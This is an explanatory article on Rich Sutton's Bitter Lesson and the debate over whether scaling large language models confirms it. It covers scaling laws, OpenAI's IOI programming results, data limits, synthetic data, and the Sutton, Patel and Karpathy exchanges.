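# Sutton's Bitter Lesson and the dispute over whether scaling large language models vindicates it

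## What does the Bitter Lesson say, and why was it taken as a case for scaling LLMs?

Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on his website, that seventy years of artificial intelligence (AI) research show that general methods that take advantage of computation in the long run outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

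The essay became famous while companies were building large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text, then train it further to be useful. Many LLM developers took the models' success as proof of the Bitter Lesson, although Sutton doubts that LLMs are an instance of it.

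### Search, learning and self-play

Sutton's argument rests on two kinds of method, search and learning. Search means using computation to try many possible moves or solutions and keep the best. A chess program searches by working through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, and then plays the move that leads to the best positions.

Learning means adjusting a system's internal numbers based on data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the data come from the system's own actions. It tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Rewards often arrive late, in chess only at the end of the game, so many RL systems also learn a value function, which estimates from the current position how well things will turn out. Sutton explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025)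 that when a player takes a piece, the estimated chance of winning rises, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. In self-play, a system learns a game this way by playing against copies of itself, without records of human games.

### The argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. If the price halves every two years, for example, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A typical research project ends before the price falls much, so most researchers have worked as if the available computation were constant. On that assumption, almost the only way to improve a system is to build in what they know about the task.

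Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first and is personally satisfying to researchers. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hinder further progress. The breakthrough then comes from people who take the opposite approach and scale up search and learning. The lesson is bitter because the winning method owes little to the insights other researchers had spent years working out.

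Sutton writes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they tend to. He gives three reasons: time spent on one is unavailable for the other, researchers become committed to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. The first two reasons are about researchers rather than the systems themselves, and a laboratory with enough staff could in principle pursue both approaches at once. Sutton's concession that the two can be compatible matters for LLMs, which combine enormous amounts of computation and human writing.

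### The four cases

Most computer chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game's structure. But IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive, deep search and special hardware. Researchers who favored the human-knowledge approach objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written about the essay, calls Deep Blue a hybrid because its success depended on expert chess knowledge as well as search. Deep Blue is therefore a less pure example than Sutton suggests. DeepMind's later AlphaZero is a cleaner one because, as Nielsen notes, it started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

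Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Programmers had worked hard to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game and its special features, and Sutton judges that all these efforts proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. Learning mattered more in Go than it had in chess in 1997, because the successful Go programs learned their value functions through self-play.

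The speech recognition example is a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Many entrants relied on human knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and estimate the chain's probabilities from recordings. Statistics and computation then gradually came to dominate all of language processing. Sutton regards deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on huge datasets, as a further step in the same direction, with even less human knowledge and even more computation.

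Computer vision programs once looked for edges, "generalized cylinders" (simple solid shapes that a program could combine to represent an object) or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small image patches). Deep neural networks replaced all of these methods. Sutton acknowledges that the networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and certain invariances. So here too the more successful method included some human design, though far less than the methods it replaced.

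Sutton told Patel that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and that it need not hold for the next seventy years. He does not treat it as a law, and four successes chosen in hindsight cannot establish one.

The essay nevertheless ends with a recommendation. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents, and build in only the methods a system needs to find such things out for itself. He wants agents "that can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have discovered.

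### How developers train an LLM

Whether LLMs belong on this list depends on how they come by their abilities. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. A program cuts a very large body of text, most of it by people, into tokens (words or parts of words), and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": the network receives the first three words, and what counts is the probability it gave to the fourth. The prediction error, or loss, is an average over all N tokens of the text:

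L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the probability was 0.05. Training adjusts the network's numbers in small steps to lower L, which researchers also call the log-perplexity.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on demonstrations so that it learns to reproduce good answers to sample requests. This is imitation learning, in which a system learns what people said or did in a given situation. In the RL stage, the model produces its own answers, and a reward favours the better ones. The reward may reflect human preferences. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer instead, which works well for mathematics and code. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, and the later stages let the model access it.

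### The case that LLMs fit the lesson

The formula for L contains no grammar, dictionary or theory of meaning. Earlier language systems had such components, often with a separate design for each task, but a single training objective has replaced them. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large corpus, though from a distance the field may look like a collection of techniques for particular abilities.

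Loss on this objective also falls predictably as computation increases. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, found that loss follows a power law in model size, dataset size and computation. Such a fitted formula is called a scaling law. For loss L and computation C, it has roughly the form L ∝ C^(−α), where α is a small positive number. If α is 0.05, every tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. The gain is modest, but a developer can predict it before paying for the training run, and hand-built language systems had offered nothing comparable. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. The benefits of size continued, as the writer Gwern Branwen observed in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, although many had expected diminishing returns.

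Loss measures how well a model predicts, not how useful it is, so the argument depends on a link between the two. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes that link in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

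The most recent public figures are harder to interpret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This is evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped producing gains. But OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training computation, since only that would show how much of the fall came from more computation and how much from better methods or data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss hardly differed between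 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later training stages.

Those stages can also make use of more computation. In a review of 2025 quoted by the blog hsu.cy (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that RL with verifiable rewards delivered so much ability for its cost that developers gave it computation meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size, but their RL runs grew much longer. Developers could also let a trained model reason before answering, and the longer it reasoned, the better it performed. Advocates can therefore argue that LLMs use both of Sutton's methods, because they learn during pretraining and RL and do a kind of search when they try out several lines of thought.

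Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that the essay has become "a bit of biblical text" inside the laboratories. Researchers routinely judge whether an idea is worth pursuing by asking if it is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from added computation. They assume that LLMs pass this test because the scaling laws show performance rising with computation. This is good evidence of what the laboratories believe, but it is only a partial reading of Sutton, since the test ignores how much human knowledge went into a method.

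*Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, notes on a podcast with Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, reports that the tool's team keeps a framed copy of the essay on the wall. Cherny uses "scaffolding" for all the code around the model. He said engineers can write more of it and gain perhaps 10 to 20 per cent in some domain, or wait for the next model.

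Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he arrived at the idea before the essay appeared. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei*, he recalled an internal document of 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and called its thesis "basically the same" as Sutton's. Clever new techniques matter little, on this view, and only a few things matter much. Amodei listed seven:

- the amount of raw computation
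- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can scale very far, such as text prediction or the pursuit of a goal in RL
- two conditions, normalisation and conditioning, that keep the calculation numerically stable

Amodei illustrated the part about breadth with OpenAI's first models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of web pages and generalised better. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression that nobody had programmed. Amodei expects RL to generalise in the same way as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and he reports that performance again rises with the logarithm of training time.

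Amodei's list closely matches Sutton's essay on computation and on objectives that scale, but less closely on data. Two of his seven items concern data, which in pretraining is overwhelmingly text that people wrote. Sutton identifies search and learning as the methods that matter and does not call for any particular body of human material.

### A test in competitive programming

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a strategy of the kind Sutton warns against with a more general method. It covers LLMs that OpenAI trained with RL to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI adapted its general-purpose model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The adapted model, o1-ioi, had extra RL on programming tasks and used a contest strategy that engineers had designed by hand. The later model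 o3 had more RL and no hand-designed strategy.

Under this strategy, engineers divided each contest problem into its subtasks and sampled 10,000 candidate programs from the model for each subtask. The model also wrote generators that produced 256 test inputs per subtask, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them. It then ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and with penalties that the engineers had tuned on problems from earlier years. Finally, it submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, rotating through the subtasks and starting with the hardest.

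OpenAI first tested the models on simulated contests from CodeForces, a competition website that rates human programmers. The contests took place after the training data's cut-off date.

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no RL for reasoning) | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra RL on programming only | 1807 | 93rd |
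| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full hand-designed strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The hand-designed strategy was worth about 400 rating points to o1-ioi. Further general training then carried o3 another 510 points beyond it.

At the IOI, o1-ioi competed live under the human rules and scored 213 of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. A random choice of 50 submissions would have averaged 156, so the strategy added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, giving it each problem whole. OpenAI drew 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

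Two details suggest why. When OpenAI raised the submission limit to 10,000 per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14 without any selection strategy, so it could already write programs good enough for gold but had trouble picking them out. During RL, o3 had also learned to check its own work. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the outputs of the two. The engineers had built a cruder form of that comparison into o1-ioi by hand.

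This follows the pattern of the 2019 essay on a small scale. Built-in knowledge helped at once, but a general method overtook it within about half a year. The comparison was not fully controlled, however. OpenAI did not publish how much computation each model used, and it did not report results for o3 with the hand-designed strategy added, which would have shown whether the strategy still helped. The version of o3 tested on the IOI problems was also later than the one tested on CodeForces and had fresher training data, although OpenAI states that the contest took place after the model's training cut-off and that a search found none of the problems in the training set.

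Designed strategies are also still in use. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. Their method generates many programs, clusters them by behaviour, ranks the clusters and submits in rotation, much as o1-ioi did. This is consistent with Sutton's account, because he expects built-in knowledge to help people who have a fixed model and want to win a contest now, and because the method is also a form of search.

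The o3 model no longer needed designers' knowledge, which is what researchers know about a task and write into a system's structure or rules. But both o1-ioi and o3 were pretrained on human text, and the experiment did not vary the human knowledge in that data, which is the part of an LLM that Sutton objects to.

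## Why does Sutton say that LLMs fall short of his lesson?

Sutton's answers in the interview Patel published on 26 September 2025 were more qualified than its title, which says that he "thinks LLMs are a dead end". He called it "an interesting question" whether LLMs are a case of the Bitter Lesson, because they use massive computation but are also built with a great deal of human knowledge. When Patel asked what had surprised him most in AI, Sutton first mentioned LLMs. Researchers once called search and learning "weak methods", because they use only general principles, and called methods that draw on human knowledge "strong". Sutton said that the weak methods have "totally won", and he counted neural networks' success at language among their wins.

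In the Sequoia Capital interview, which MyPodcastData's *Training Data* listing dates to 18 August 2026, Sutton called LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He said that developers could feed in the internet and get a much more capable system through scale alone, but that the internet is finite, so the reliance on human knowledge eventually holds LLMs back. He also praised them as "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he put at 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. He is frustrated that people treat this part as the whole of intelligence.

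Sutton's claim that LLMs fall short of his lesson is a prediction. He told Patel that he expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better than LLMs, which would then be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

### The argument

Sutton's answers in the two interviews fit together as an argument in five steps:

1. LLMs improve with computation only up to the limits of the text that people have written.
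2. That text shows what people said in a situation, and not what follows from an action.
3. A system without a goal has no standard of better and worse, so it cannot correct itself.
4. Learning from experience has no such limits, because an agent that acts keeps getting new data and can compare the results with its goal.
5. Systems that learn from experience will therefore overtake LLMs.

The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that experience is a practical source of learning on a large scale and that LLM developers will fail to add it to their own models in time.

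### Text, actions and goals

Patel objected that a network could hardly imitate trillions of tokens without building a model of the world. Sutton replied that LLMs imitate people, who do have such a model. He argued that LLMs predict what a person would say, but a world model has to predict what will happen.

Patel then pointed out that an LLM in training predicts the next token and adjusts when it is wrong. Sutton regards the next token as the model's own action, not the world's response to it. If a user gives a chatbot an answer that nobody would have expected, the chatbot can use the answer in its next reply, but its weights (the network's adjustable numbers) don't change. In Sutton's sense, the chatbot was not surprised, because it learned nothing from the answer.

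Sutton also denies that predicting tokens is a goal, since the prediction does not influence the tokens. He uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In RL the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can test a hint that people give it about what to do. Sutton sees no such test in an LLM, and because he takes prior knowledge to be an initial belief about some truth, he concludes that pretraining cannot supply it.

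Sutton held a version of this view long before LLMs. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he argued that a successful AI must be able to tell for itself whether it is working correctly, or else a person has to. In a note dated the day before, he wrote that it must be able to verify knowledge it has "gained or been given". Writing that there is a book on the table is much easier than spelling out the sights and touches that would let a robot confirm it.

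Sutton's claim that LLMs have no ground truth is too strong as a description of pretraining, where the loss defines a right answer for every token. That answer is whatever the author wrote, so the loss rewards a model for reproducing the author's errors too. His objection therefore applies better to pretraining than to RL with verifiable rewards, which depend on correct answers. When Patel raised the gold-medal results of LLMs at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton granted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics is different because it involves working out the consequences of known rules, while an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves.

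The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that, in a June 2026 talk, Sutton described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a system produces different options, tests them and keeps what works. He also said that imitation can be extremely useful when it is faster or cheaper than the original. On this account, a model that only generates text lacks the evaluation step, but a proof checker or a set of software tests can supply it. Sutton's point about goals is therefore a much stronger objection to a model that has only been pretrained than to one that has also gone through RL on checkable tasks.

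### How far human text can take a model

A scaling law with separate terms for model size and data puts numbers on the claim that text runs out:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of weights in the model and D the number of tokens in its training text. A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The three terms mean the following:

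- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Many words could follow "I really like", and no predictor can always know which one the author chose.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text.

If D stays fixed while N grows, A/N^a shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^b. According to the formula, making the model larger cannot bring the loss below that value without more text.

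In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the results. Their constants are the best known but have been superseded. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

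For D, the latest estimate of the stock of human text is from June 2024. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put public text at around 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and possible repeated training on the same text. They expected developers to use all of it at some time between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Typical training sets are smaller, between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

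With 300 trillion tokens, B/D^b is 2085.43/(3 × 10^14)^0.3658, or about 0.011. The floor is then 1.817 + 0.011 = 1.828. The formula gives these losses for models of increasing size:

| Weights in the model | Loss, 20 trillion tokens | Loss, 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.918 | 1.900 |
| 1 trillion | 1.878 | 1.860 |
| 10 trillion | 1.860 | 1.842 |
| 100 trillion | 1.852 | 1.834 |
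| no limit | 1.846 | 1.828 |

When models are trained on the full stock of text, going from 100 billion weights to 1 trillion lowers the loss by 0.040, but going from 10 trillion to 100 trillion lowers it by only 0.008. This supports Sutton's claim that additional computation helps less and less once the amount of text is fixed.

The shortage of text, however, accounts for very little of the floor. Unlimited human text would lower it only from 1.828 to 1.817. Epoch AI, the research group that estimated the stock of text, gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, which puts the floor between 1.833 and 1.824. Nearly all of the floor is E, which comes from the unpredictability of human writing. These numbers fit Sutton's complaint about what text contains better than his complaint that there is too little of it, because even a model that predicted human text perfectly would have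 learned only to predict what people write.

The floor also depends on the choice of formula. The constants come from runs on at most 500 billion tokens, so applying them to 300 trillion means extrapolating 600-fold. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the same data and got almost identical constants, but two statistical methods that assume no particular formula fitted the data better. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compared two formulas on 117 training runs. The formula above implied a permanent loss of about 0.22, while the other implied none and fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82 per cent instead of 1.03.

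A limit on how low loss can go doesn't limit how capable a model can become, either. Loss is an average over many predictions, so a tiny improvement in it can include the one step on which a proof depends. RL can also make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting human text. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even though, as Mowshowitz noted, their pretraining loss hardly changed.

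### Synthetic data

Because the supply of human text is limited, developers have turned to synthetic data, which a program or another model produces. Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia interviewers, asked Sutton whether using synthetic data was a general method that leverages computation. He said no and called it "just a big mistake".

Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton to build an alternative to LLMs, gave as the first reason that someone has to decide which data is good, since anyone can write a program that produces endless useless or harmful data. Huang suggested using the loss curve to see which dataset helped more. Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on vacation. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. A company would need experts who understood the problem before it could make synthetic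 data for the drone, but the drone could gather its own experience by flying.

Sutton argued that simulated data would be wrong because the program that generates it is small compared with the world. He doubted that a simulation could capture the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking.

Huang then said that several newer self-driving car companies get good results by training mainly in simulation and adjusting the system for real roads afterwards. Javed did not dispute the results, but asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and how often they had to correct it after finding that it differed from the road. If every task needs such a team, only tasks that justify one will get solved. Sutton added that the car will still encounter something unexpected on real roads. Javed does want agents to learn from simulators, but ones that the agents build from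 their own experience and can correct on their own.

According to this reply, simulation can work but does not generalise easily. In an August 2026 article on Sutton's remarks, The Next Web notes that this objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers and people have less to judge. It also reports that NVIDIA has released about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining data, half the size of the largest typical training set.

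Whether synthetic data damages models appears to depend on how developers use it. According to The Next Web, Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models degrade when developers train them repeatedly on their own output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when it accumulates alongside human data. The second finding answers the worry about this degradation, but leaves open whether synthetic data can teach a model something that neither its makers nor the earlier model knew.

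### The big world hypothesis

The dispute over simulators stems from what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. As a doctoral student, Javed argued in the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *AI Seminar Series 2023* that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so even with infinite data the agent could not represent the best policy (its rule for choosing actions) or the best value function.

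Sutton considers it obvious that the world is more complex than any agent in it, because it contains many other agents, some just as complex. Any agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have taught in advance. Sutton infers that an agent has to keep learning throughout its life.

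Earlier formal versions of the big world hypothesis set an explicit limit on the agent's capacity. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* instead treats the agent as part of the environment, which constrains it however large it grows. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues. If the latter is right, an agent trained on enough varied simulations should converge on the process that generates reality and cope with the real world immediately. Which view is closer to the truth is an empirical question, and the answer may be different for driving than for the minds of other people.

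The big world hypothesis is a good argument for continued learning, but not against starting with human text, since a rough approximation from text can be a useful place to begin.

In chess or Go, the rules provide a perfect simulator, so a computer can play as many games against itself as the available computation allows. A robot or an AI office assistant gathers experience only as fast as the world responds, and extra computation does not make a customer reply sooner. Sutton's partial answer is that digital agents can share what they learn, so an agent's copies can start with what it has already learned. He also says that agents learn from everything they sense as well as from rewards.

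The method that Sutton expects to overtake LLMs is still largely unbuilt. He told Sequoia that AI has essentially no examples yet of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. Javed narrowed this claim to models that use abstractions the system discovered for itself.

### Lock-in and prior knowledge

Patel asked why developers could not start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that in every case of the Bitter Lesson, people could have started with human knowledge and then added the scalable methods. He said there is "never any reason why that has to be bad", but that in practice it always has been. In his account, people get locked into the human-knowledge approach, and others with more scalable methods overtake them. He said he was speculating about the psychological cause.

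This is a historical claim about how researchers behave. Sutton rejects the stronger claim that human knowledge must hold a system back. He told Sequoia that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", because whatever a mind learns becomes prior knowledge for what it learns next. Javed said that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning when people use it.

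Sutton's argument about ground truth fits awkwardly with this. If text prediction cannot supply any prior knowledge, then an LLM is inherently a bad starting point, however open-minded its developers are. But once developers train an LLM with RL, the rewards can test what it absorbed from text, which meets the condition Sutton set for using human hints.

Javed added a commercial reason for lock-in. He thinks the large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept new learning algorithms, which would at first perform worse than today's LLMs. He also thinks developers could not apply these algorithms to an existing LLM and would need to train a new model from scratch, because the algorithms have to learn, while the network is acquiring its knowledge, how quickly each weight should change.

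Sutton said of LLM assistants that "their weights never change", but Javed named two exceptions from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and then updates its autocomplete model in one batch. He accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because a single user cannot teach a personal copy of the model anything specific. Updating on one example at a time would allow that, but with current methods it damages what the network has learned.

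## Does starting from human text hold a system back?

About a week after the Sutton interview, Patel (2025) accepted much of Sutton's criticism of LLMs in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He agrees that LLMs need far too much data, that the supply of human data will run out, and that the models stop learning once people start using them. He also expects that a method that starts with no knowledge will eventually outperform every system trained before it. But he thinks LLMs will be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) and will then build the kind of successors Sutton describes. He and Sutton disagree about whether human text is a good place to begin.

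### Imitation as a first stage

Patel borrows an analogy from Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who compared pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but the societies of 1800 could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Patel thinks human text is a similar intermediate step, cheap and plentiful enough to get AI to the next stage. Sutton answers that, historically, researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into it. The analogy shows that a finite resource can be worth using, but it does not show that AI needs human text.

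Patel also argues that imitation learning and RL are continuous. He describes imitation as RL with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and earns a reward that depends on how well it guessed. The mathematics is indeed similar. In their simplest forms, the two methods change a model's weights in these directions:

Imitation: gradient of ln p(the author's token)

RL: r × gradient of ln p(the model's own answer)

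Here p is the probability that the model gives to the text, r is the reward, and the gradient is the direction of weight change that raises ln p fastest. Both methods make a piece of text more likely, but in imitation a person chose the text, while in RL the model produced it and the reward depends on how it turned out. Sutton's objection is about that difference, so the similarity of the formulas does not answer it.

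Patel's practical argument is better. He grants that text only shows what a person was likely to say, and asks whether learning this helps a model learn from real results later. After RL, pretrained models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote entire working applications. Nobody yet knows how to train a model to do either from scratch.

The difficulty is that RL can only reinforce successes that actually occur. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain this for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to one problem and compares their rewards:

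A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage, A, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of an answer. Suppose one of eight answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. An untrained network that produces random tokens would almost never write a correct proof, so it would learn nothing from nearly every group of eight answers.

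In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy described running into the same problem at OpenAI, before LLMs existed, with an agent that was supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent started by pressing keys and clicking more or less at random, so rewards were too rare for it to learn. Developers now build such agents on top of LLMs, and Karpathy concludes that the language model has to come first.

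Patel's support for this route has limits. Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if developers really are close to a system that learns as people do, training LLMs on one checkable skill after another is "doomed".

### What animals start with

Sutton takes animals as his model for AI, and nobody trains animals on examples of correct behaviour. He told Patel that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any target to copy, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel replied by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution. In Henrich's account, hunting seals in the Arctic takes too many steps for one person to reason out, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed but called such imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

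Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals do not learn by supervised training. They may watch demonstrations, but nobody directly controls their movements during learning, as supervised training does with a model's outputs. However, he denies that animals start from scratch. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it could not do if it began by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has already prepared its brain. Developers cannot repeat evolution, but they can pretrain a model on internet text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Pretraining gives a network with billions of weights a usable starting point for RL. He regards the Bitter Lesson as an ideal to pursue and LLMs as "practically" in line with it, at least compared with much of what came before.

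Patel put an objection to Karpathy on Sutton's behalf. He argued that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to supply an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the analogy between pretraining and evolution is imperfect. He thinks pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds internal circuits for general skills, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. He said the facts are "probably holding back the neural networks overall", because models rely on them too much and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

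Karpathy defends pretraining, but he concedes a substantial point to Sutton by accepting that human text can hold a system back. He wants to remove the excess knowledge afterwards, while Sutton would rather not depend on human text in the first place. Karpathy's plan works only if researchers can separate the skills from the facts, which he presents as a problem for future research.

### The cost of learning everything again

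In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Andrew Trask of the nonprofit OpenMined estimates how much computation developers save by using human text. He says relearning everything that nature and humanity have learned could take more than 10^50 operations, counting the neural activity of every organism in our evolutionary history. Current models use around 10^26, which leaves a gap of a factor of 10^24, or about 80 doublings. If the price of computation halved every two years, closing the gap at a constant budget would take about 160 years.

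Trask does not derive his figure of 10^50 operations, but his other figures allow a rough check. With about 10^30 organisms over 4.5 billion years, or 1.4 × 10^17 seconds, every organism would have to perform about 700 operations a second to reach that total. Most organisms, however, are microbes, which have no neurons. If instead 10^21 small animals had each performed 10,000 operations a second for 600 million years, the total would be about 2 × 10^41. That is about 500 million times smaller than Trask's figure but still about 10^15 times what a current model uses. His number is therefore unreliable, but his conclusion that repeating evolution would take too much computation for anyone to carry out holds up.

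Sutton, however, wants researchers to design the learning algorithm rather than repeat evolution. An agent would then use that algorithm during its own lifetime. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a common but very uncertain assumption, then 30 years of life take about 10^24 operations, or a hundredth of Trask's figure for a current model. Whether the relevant amount of computation is closer to 10^24 or 10^41 operations depends on how much of what evolution supplies is knowledge and how much is a way of learning, the question that divided Patel and Karpathy. The lower figure also requires an algorithm as good as the brain's, which nobody has.

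Sutton's separate answer on cost is that developers can copy a trained agent. Every child has to learn about the world anew, and he told Patel that avoiding this repetition would save far more than learning from people would. He told Sequoia Capital that he expects copying to also replace expensive retraining on internet data.

Developers can copy an agent that has learned from experience, which spreads the cost of training it over all the copies. But Trask's argument is about the cost of training the original, which someone must pay first. Developers can copy LLMs just as easily, so copying does not in itself favour learning from experience.

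### The precedent from Go

Sutton's main precedent is the board game Go. He told Patel that AlphaZero improved on DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo because it "did not use human knowledge but just went from experience". The detailed evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described in 2017. It learned in a loop:

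1. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. A search runs 1,600 simulations from that position, guided by the network, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program picks its moves using π until the game ends, with a result z of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to lower (z − v)² − Σ π ln p, plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large.

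The term with π and p in AlphaGo Zero's loss has the same form as the loss in LLM pretraining. AlphaGo Zero also learned by copying, in a sense, but it copied the results of its own search rather than human moves.

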